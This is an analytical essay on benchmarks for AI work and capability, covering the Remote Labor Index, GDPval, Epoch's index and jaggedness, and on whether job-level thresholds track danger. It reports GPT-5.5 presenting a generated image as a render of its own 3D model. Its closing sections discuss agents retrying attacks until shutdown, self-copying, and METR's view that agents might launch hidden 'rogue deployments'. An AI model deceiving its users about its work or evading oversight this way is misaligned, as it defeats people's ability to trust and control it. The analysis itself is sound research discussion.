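In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best earlier score was 4.2%, for Opus 4.6. The July results are the latest published, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 successes in the 240 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from that month, gives 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have reached 14.6%. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. The usual 95% margin of error for Fable 5's score is about five percentage points, so it is still well ahead of every model from 2025.

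But the agents also worked under better conditions than at launch, when the main computer-use setup stopped after one hour by default and costs could not exceed $30 per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for improvement. The Center compared the new results with older models' scores from weaker setups, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models. Some of the rise surely came from them, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with a similar setup, though its larger budget may have helped.

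The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge was far too generous to newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where humans had passed 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom, which it presented as a render of that model but had made with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but AI judges are still poor at operating such software. The judge did rank the models almost correctly (*ρ* = 0.90), so it could help compare them, but it can't show how many projects each can do.

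Even human evaluation is hard for outsiders to check, because only ten of the 240 projects are public. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* marks the test as "Not enough info".

### Why the two tests disagree

The simplest way to compare the tests is to look at the same model on both:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Freelancers had already completed them |
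| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
| Context supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| To pass, AI's work must | Win or tie against a professional's | Match a freelancer's and be acceptable to a client |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best model, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Differences in context can't explain the gap, since both tests supply everything the agent needs. Task length may not explain it either, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, but when the Center for AI Safety sorted the freelance projects by human time, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly. The Center concluded that time horizons can't describe performance on the index. The models still couldn't do some work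 that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The type of product probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index deliberately left out most writing. To make an animation, an agent must also operate graphics software and see whether the result looks right. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents worked on Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. Agents in the command-line setup depended on a separate video generator that garbled text. A human freelancer would also have done worse with those tools, so some of the early failures reflect the test conditions.

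GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both require the AI to do at least as well as a person, but they judge the work differently. A GDPval grader chooses between two pieces of work, so a flawed one can win if the other is worse. Remote Labor Index evaluators are told to fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how either group made its decisions, including whether they thought like paying customers or were swayed by the work's appearance.

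A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, suggests that office work isn't always easy for AI. Its tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take experts about two hours, and the best model in February 2026 scored only 30%. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include unrelated projects, as an employee would, which may explain some of the difficulty. But Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the low score doesn't show how AI would do on typical work in these fields.

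The gap therefore comes mostly from which work the designers chose. An office manager who wants first drafts of reports will learn more from GDPval, and a client who wants to buy an animation will learn more from the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even perfect scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

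### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch's Automation Reports come closer to an ordinary job than either test does. In the October evaluation, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

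Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with the 65% mentioned earlier, but no model could reliably meet the standard for employees. This was true even of GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Fable 5.1, which was only three points behind.

A model that scores 65% may be much less than 65% of the way to doing the job. If a task has ten criteria and Epoch accepts only work that meets all of them, the chances multiply, as in the earlier example of a ten-step job. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% per criterion it would do so 35% of the time, and at 98%, 82% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how a model's score could rise for a long time with little effect on an employer, and then suddenly have a large effect.

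The remaining 35% may also be the harder part. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run. Fable 5.1 could look at many examples of Epoch's style when it designed a chart, but it included too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Both failures involve judgement about what to leave out, which is hard to put into an instruction.

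Epoch removed basic chart-making from the evaluation once Fable 5.1 could do it, which is similar to leaving writing out of the Remote Labor Index. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the organisation's work. A count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would show this better than the average. The evaluation has only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so both measures are weak evidence about other employers.

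### Which work a benchmark should cover

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to how GDPval chose its occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, because many tasks already don't justify paying for a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on work where those models matter most.

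The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI self-improvement. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The highest score was 12% when GDPx appeared on 1 November 2026. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. These low scores leave plenty of room to tell future models apart, but they don't show how far AI is behind people, because a professional might also fail many of the tasks.

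SemiAnalysis points out that real estate makes up a large share of GDP partly because official statistics count the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Nobody does any work to produce most of that value, so it is a poor reason to test AI on the tasks of estate agents.

But to choose domains by expected impact, designers must already know where AI will have an impact, which is one of the things people want to learn from benchmarks. A broad sample can show where the designers' expectations are wrong. Nothing in METR's results on software tasks suggested that human time would stop predicting AI success in design and multimedia projects. The Center for AI Safety found this only because it tested such projects. Mertens and colleagues needed more than 3,000 tasks from across the labour market to test whether AI improves like a wave or a rising tide. A government that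 wants to know which workers AI might affect also needs results for ordinary jobs, including those where a cheap model is good enough.

GDPx is better suited to tracking the leading models in a few fields, including some that matter for safety. Even there, its scores depend on whether a model attempts a task as well as on how well it can do it. Safety classifiers, which companies add to block dangerous requests, sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three domains and consider either ranking defensible. As with cheating, a customer should count a refusal as a failure, but somebody who wants to know what the model could do without the classifier should not.

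### What a price measures

Benchmarks built from paid work can be used to measure AI by the price of the work it can do. Price has an advantage over a job title or an exam score because it shows that somebody thought the work was worth the money. Prices also tend to rise with the amount of work. In the Remote Labor Index, the correlation between a project's price and the time it took was 0.785, with both on logarithmic scales. For GDPval, OpenAI calculated each task's value by multiplying the estimated hours by the median wage in that occupation, so within an occupation, a task's value is proportional to its estimated hours.

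A task's price reflects hourly pay as well as length, so it should measure difficulty better than length alone if well-paid work is harder. But GPT-5 did far better on GDPval, where the average task is worth $361 for 404 minutes of work (about $54 an hour), than on the Remote Labor Index, where the average freelance project paid $633 for 28.9 hours (about $22 an hour). Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than a typical Remote Labor Index project.

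Wages reflect skill, but they also depend on factors that don't make a task harder or easier for a language model, such as how many people can do the work and want to. Lawyers earn more because their profession restricts who may practise, while freelancers on Upwork compete with people in countries where wages are much lower. A structural engineer who signs off a calculation also charges for accepting liability if the building fails.

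The price of a job can change with demand even when the work stays the same. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and also involved more hours.

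Progress in AI can lower the price of the work it learns to do. If a benchmark used current prices, an agent that mastered logo design could appear to earn less each year as logos got cheaper, even if its logos improved. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by using the original prices, but its dollar figures gradually become out of date as the cost of the work changes.

Agents can also rank differently by dollars earned than by success rate. At launch, Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180. The most expensive of the index's 240 projects cost $22,500, so completing it would raise an agent's share of the total dollar value by about 16 percentage points, but its automation rate by only 0.4. SWE-Lancer may show a similar effect, since a programming job's price there had no correlation with AI success. A client will pay a lot to fix a bug that stops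 customers from buying anything, even if the fix is one line of code.

Prices are more appropriate for estimating how much money AI could save, but even then the estimate can overstate the savings. Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage fall in the cost of a whole set of projects if each one goes to the cheapest option that produces acceptable work. Suppose two projects cost $500 each with a freelancer, and an agent costs $50 per project but succeeds at only one. The cost falls from $1,000 to $550, so autoflation is 45%. A client who doesn't know in advance which project the agent will fail pays $600 for both attempts and a freelancer, and also has to spend time checking which piece of work is unusable.

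## Uneven abilities and the limits of a single level

GPT-5 did well on the reports and spreadsheets in GDPval and badly on the animations and drawings in the Remote Labor Index, so either score alone would have given an employer a poor idea of what the model could do. Job grades and time horizons have the same limitation because they give one level to a system with many abilities. How much this matters depends on how uneven the abilities are and how people use the level.

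### What makes a profile jagged

An AI system's profile is its set of scores on different kinds of task. A jagged profile has peaks far above human level and troughs far below it. In *Phrase*, O'Toole (2026) traces this use of "jagged" to a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier" and to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

People are uneven too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with a group of people. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, the human average *μ* and the human standard deviation *σ*, and calculate

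*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They cap *z* at a limit such as ±3, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values. Their example uses the AIME mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | *z*, mathematics | *z*, visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
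| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better at both mathematics and the puzzles, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles. A model two standard deviations above people at everything would have a *J* of zero, so a smooth profile doesn't mean that a model is at human level. The index also depends on which people the evaluator chooses as the baseline. The mathematics baseline here is a group of experts, and both models would look more jagged if their mathematics were compared with that of ordinary adults.

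Jaggedness is different from unreliability. A pocket calculator is jagged but completely reliable, because it always gets long division right and can't write a letter. Retrying helps with an unreliable agent but not with one that fails the same tasks every time. GPT-5, for example, failed about a third of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt. To get more out of such an agent, its user has to find out which tasks to give to someone else.

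### Two systems with the same average

Consider two invented systems, with these success rates on five abilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.852 |
| System B | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 |

Although A and B have the same average score, B is better at a job with five independent steps, one for each ability, that all have to go right. A succeeds 0.99⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 29% of the time and B succeeds 0.852⁵ ≈ 45% of the time. But if somebody could cause harm with the first ability alone, A would be more dangerous, because it would succeed 99% of the time and B 85%.

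If one system were at least as good as the other at everything, any sensible summary would put it first. When each system is better at something, their profiles are incomparable, and the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. The power mean makes this choice explicit:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₅ᵖ) / 5)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the five success rates. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to weak abilities, so A falls to 0.68 at *p* = −1, while B stays at 0.852 for every *p*. A's score approaches the success rate of its weakest ability (0.30) as *p* falls toward −∞, and that of its strongest (0.99) as *p* rises toward +∞.

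*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates AI scores with a range of exponents in this way. It emphasizes the weakest abilities on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. For an AI system, the effect depends on whether anyone can work around the deficiency.

Suppose a person takes over the fifth step and gets it right 99% of the time. The job now succeeds 95% of the time with A (0.99⁵) and 52% of the time with B (0.852⁴ × 0.99). An employer who knows about A's weakness should therefore choose A, even though A is worse when working alone. For a similar reason, Morris and colleagues hypothesize that highly jagged systems may tend to complement human workers, while smoother ones may replace them quite suddenly once they become cheap enough.

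### The consultant experiment

Working around a weakness requires knowing where it is. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first released in 2023), which introduced the jagged frontier, found that even skilled professionals often didn't know. In its randomised experiment, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

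One group of tasks involved inventing a product and planning its launch. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other assignment was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would do badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

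The experiment measured people using AI, and anyone in the AI groups could have ignored GPT-4 and worked alone. The fall of about 19 percentage points therefore shows that many consultants trusted the model on a task where they shouldn't have. The researchers picked this task because AI would fail at it, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the tasks that defeated it reveal little about current models. But users still have to find a model's weaknesses, and that may get harder as the weaknesses become less obvious.

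### Where the gaps are in late 2026

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, wrote that o3 and Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where they could be used.

Mollick (2026) applies the same label to a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and considers Fable "almost" there. Fable turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, with no public instructions to follow. It also developed a business plan that Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have found impressive from a team at the end of an MBA course.

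A third task was to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the scholarship and thought the finished site would have taken a person months. But Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident readings of poems without accounting for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but hadn't found any of them itself.

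Mollick isn't sure whether these were weaknesses in the model or gaps in the instructions. His is one enthusiastic user's account, and nobody gave the same vague requests to human experts for comparison. But it fits Epoch's finding that Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart. Poor taste doesn't lower a model's time horizon when the tasks are scored automatically.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports uneven benchmark scores for the model. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. These two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether Astra is jagged in Morris and colleagues' sense, because they include no human baseline. Most people would score close to zero on the mathematics and might also fail many of the computer tasks.

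An apparent weakness can also come from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar, game-like environments when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The second set-up was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. An evaluator who tried only the first might have concluded that the model was bad at this kind of puzzle.

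Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software alongside its general index of AI capability. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software, so it was the better model for a programmer despite its lower general score. Epoch AI reports that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six-point difference between Astra's mathematics and software scores corresponds to about five months of progress.

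A model can also be uneven within a single kind of work. In a test of long office assignments by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analysis but worse on presentation. A consultancy that cares about both would have to decide how far the better analysis makes up for the worse slides.

### Why one number still carries information

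Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, which is a reason not to reject single levels altogether. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis can estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores a single underlying dimension explains. In people, this dimension is called general intelligence, or *g*, and it typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor explained 66% of the variation among language models, though they thought the similarity of their benchmarks might have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically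 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

These results mean that pairs of systems in which each is better at something are much less common than they could be. If five abilities were independent, the chance that one of two systems was better at all five would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or one in 16. The chance is far greater when the abilities are highly correlated, and a system that is better at all five ranks higher however they are weighted.

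The correlations don't show why models improve at everything together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world a high general score would be poor evidence of ability at a task that developers hadn't worked on.

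Epoch AI found some evidence for the second possibility. One dimension explained about half of the variation in its data, and a second, weaker one mostly separated Claude models from the rest. The Claude models of the time were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the main factor's share of the variation peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, so it is only weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

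For comparisons with humans, it matters more that a model's abilities can be uneven even when test scores correlate perfectly across models. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a reasoning test and 10, 30 and 50 on a vision test. The correlation is exactly 1, so a single number ranks the models correctly on both tests. But if people average 70 on both, the best model is 20 points above them in reasoning and 20 points below them in vision, so no single human level describes it.

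### How Epoch fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the correlations without claiming to measure a human level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. They assume that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the item response formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best match the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

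The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and model P scores 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. P's capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's. If model Q took only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, so Q is one unit ahead of P. The method can therefore put benchmarks from different years on one scale, even though the old ones are saturated and early models would have scored zero on the new ones.

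The calculation doesn't use human results. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so Epoch AI scaled the index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores can shift slightly when new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but theirs predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its largest errors involved Claude models, which did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark involving images.

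Because the index needs no human baseline, it can include problems that nobody has solved. The index may well be a better tool than a time horizon for questions such as whether a new model is ahead of the last one or whether progress has sped up.

### What an index without people can't show

Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November. That score does not indicate whether Fable could do an entry-level researcher's job, or even whether it is more or less capable than a typical person. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's top two models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard for employees.

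The separate scores for mathematics and software don't fill this gap. Astra's 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170, so the comparison is with other models. If every model were very good at mathematics and very bad at reading a clock, they could all still have even scores on an index of this kind, because none would be unusual for an AI system. Such an index can't show a weakness that all models share unless people take the tests too.

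One can convert the index back into a human unit. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But the converted figure is also subject to the problems with human task times, and the rate may no longer hold.

The index also depends on choices that have nothing to do with AI. If Epoch divided one benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions would count for about twice as much. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. The index's equal steps, like those of IQ scores, come from modelling assumptions, as Lewis points out.

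### Scoring AI on human cognitive abilities

Other researchers still compare AI with humans but don't assign a single level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on how people's test scores correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones.

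Hendrycks and colleagues test ten components, each worth 10% of an overall AGI score. The profile of separate scores is useful, but the total, like any average, can hide a serious weakness. A system with no long-term memory would still score 90% if its other nine components were perfect, but an employee who forgot every conversation overnight would not be 90% as useful as a normal one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition more strictly, requiring human level on every ability. The models of 2024 and 2025 failed that standard, partly because of poor long-term memory storage.

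*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a sample of people, then comparing them on ten faculties. A system might be above the human median on some of these, above it on all ten, or in the top 1% on all ten. Being above the median on all ten is a demanding standard that few people would meet. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well below half.

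Human categories could also be the wrong choice. Unless a memory test measures the same ability in AI systems and people (measurement invariance), an AI system and a person with the same score may not remember things equally well at work. Morris and colleagues warn that cognitive categories could lead evaluators to overlook skills that people don't have, and that researchers still need to check whether systems that do well on cognitive tests also do well at practical work. An employer may find a list of practical skills easier to interpret, although such a list can run to thousands of entries.

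### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues present 18 scales for how much a task demands of a system, in areas such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people think. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, explains that GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale, following a detailed written guide. Researchers can compare these ratings with a system's successes and failures to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict its success on new tasks.

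Suppose a system can usually handle level 4 in logical reasoning but only level 2 in understanding other people. It will probably succeed at a long proof that requires level 4 reasoning and no understanding of people, even if the proof would take a mathematician a week. It will probably fail to write a tactful message to an upset client if the task requires only level 1 reasoning but level 3 understanding of people, even though the message would take a person ten minutes. Ranking the two tasks by how long they take people would make the message the easier one, although the system is more likely to fail at it.

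The levels don't depend on the performance of any particular group of people or models, so they don't become outdated when a new model masters a benchmark. They can also show that a test measures something other than what it is named for, such as when a mathematics test demands a lot of background knowledge. The ADeLe Team, which promotes the method, argues that an average score is informative only if people use a system under the same conditions as in the test. It was reasonable to assume this of a program that did one thing, but not of a general-purpose model.

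A profile of this kind depends on accurate ratings, and a language model may misjudge what makes a task hard for another language model. Eighteen separate levels are also harder to write into a contract or a safety policy than one. The method rates a task from its written instructions, but much of the difficulty in a week-long project comes from problems nobody knew about when writing them.

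## Whether danger follows job level

A safety policy has to state when stricter rules begin, and one job level is easier to write down than a profile of 18 abilities. Anthropic used to set a limit at the work of an entry-level researcher, and OpenAI sets one at the help that a mid-career engineer would give. People who treat such a level as a measure of danger rely on three premises:

1. An AI system needs the abilities of a worker at some grade before it can cause serious harm through its own actions.
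2. Its developer can tell when it reaches that grade.
3. Below the grade the risk is low, however many copies the developer runs and whatever it connects them to.

If these are wrong, a low grade may reassure people about a system that is already dangerous, or a high grade may alarm them about one that would soon fail on its own.

### Copies, speed and one strong skill

An employer grades one person, who works at human speed and draws a salary. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and a failed attempt may cost it very little. Suppose that an agent is trying to break into computer systems and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. Nobody would employ a security tester with that record. But the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or somebody shuts it down. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a shutdown, then

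P(success before shutdown) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If defenders respond to one failed attempt in 20, the agent eventually succeeds 17% of the time. If they respond to one in 1,000, it succeeds 91% of the time. The agent's job level is the same in both cases, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the defenders. (The formula treats attempts as independent. Agents often fail the same task repeatedly, but an attacker can move on to another target.)

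Speeding up a worker can increase output more than adding copies. Cotra points out that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person, because they have to coordinate. A researcher who thinks, reads and types ten times as fast doesn't have that problem. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI seems to have. A job grade describes what a worker can do but not how fast, so it misses this kind of gain.

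A system can also be dangerous because of one skill, like the uneven System A described earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated research, but still decided against a general release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company restricted the model because of the harm it could do to other people's software, even though its staff doubted the model's ability as a researcher.

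Anthropic's February argument had also used AI research as an early proxy for automated research in every dangerous field. On this reasoning, a model that can't do an entry-level AI researcher's job can't automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, with evidence comparing AI's progress across fields. Without one, it remains possible that a model is weak at running AI experiments but strong in another field where the harm would come sooner.

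### Strong test results and weak judgement

A high score can also exaggerate the danger. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research problem, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

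Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. An agent acting for months without its developer's permission would face many such problems. It would have to find computers to run on, guess whether anyone had noticed it and recover when its plans went wrong, all without a scoring program to measure its progress. A model that can finish a well-specified 40-hour programming task might be bad at all of this.

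Unreliability only partly reduces the danger, though, because an agent could copy itself. If each copy started more than one working replacement, on average, before it failed, the group could keep going even though no single copy lasted long. Employers have no reason to consider self-copying when they grade employees.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that agents inside these companies had both the ability and a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps operating without any person knowing about it. Starting a small one is much easier than keeping a large one running while people look for it. METR reached its conclusion months before OpenAI announced its research intern, so the agents were still below the lowest level on OpenAI's own scale.

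### What METR found at Anthropic

AI research is the best case for testing the argument, because the harm doesn't require an agent to escape or attack anybody. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, capabilities may grow faster than companies and governments can make them safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both had this danger in mind when they used job levels as thresholds.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models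 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is very uncertain, and it partly depends on the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× wouldn't be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
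| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4× |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

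METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With METR's lower and higher figures for the overall rate, that multiple would be between about 1.2 and 2.6.

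Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research is also advice on how to do it. But with so much redacted, the case for a 2× acceleration depends heavily on trust in METR, and Brinsa reports that METR's own team wasn't unanimous.

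The work AI did at Anthropic matters more to the argument about job levels than the exact rate. Bot Mutiny summarizes the assessment as finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the benefit came from AI helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

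In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR was uncertain about these observations, which it recorded in September before finishing the larger assessment. Together, the two documents describe a company whose progress has roughly doubled but which still needs its staff.

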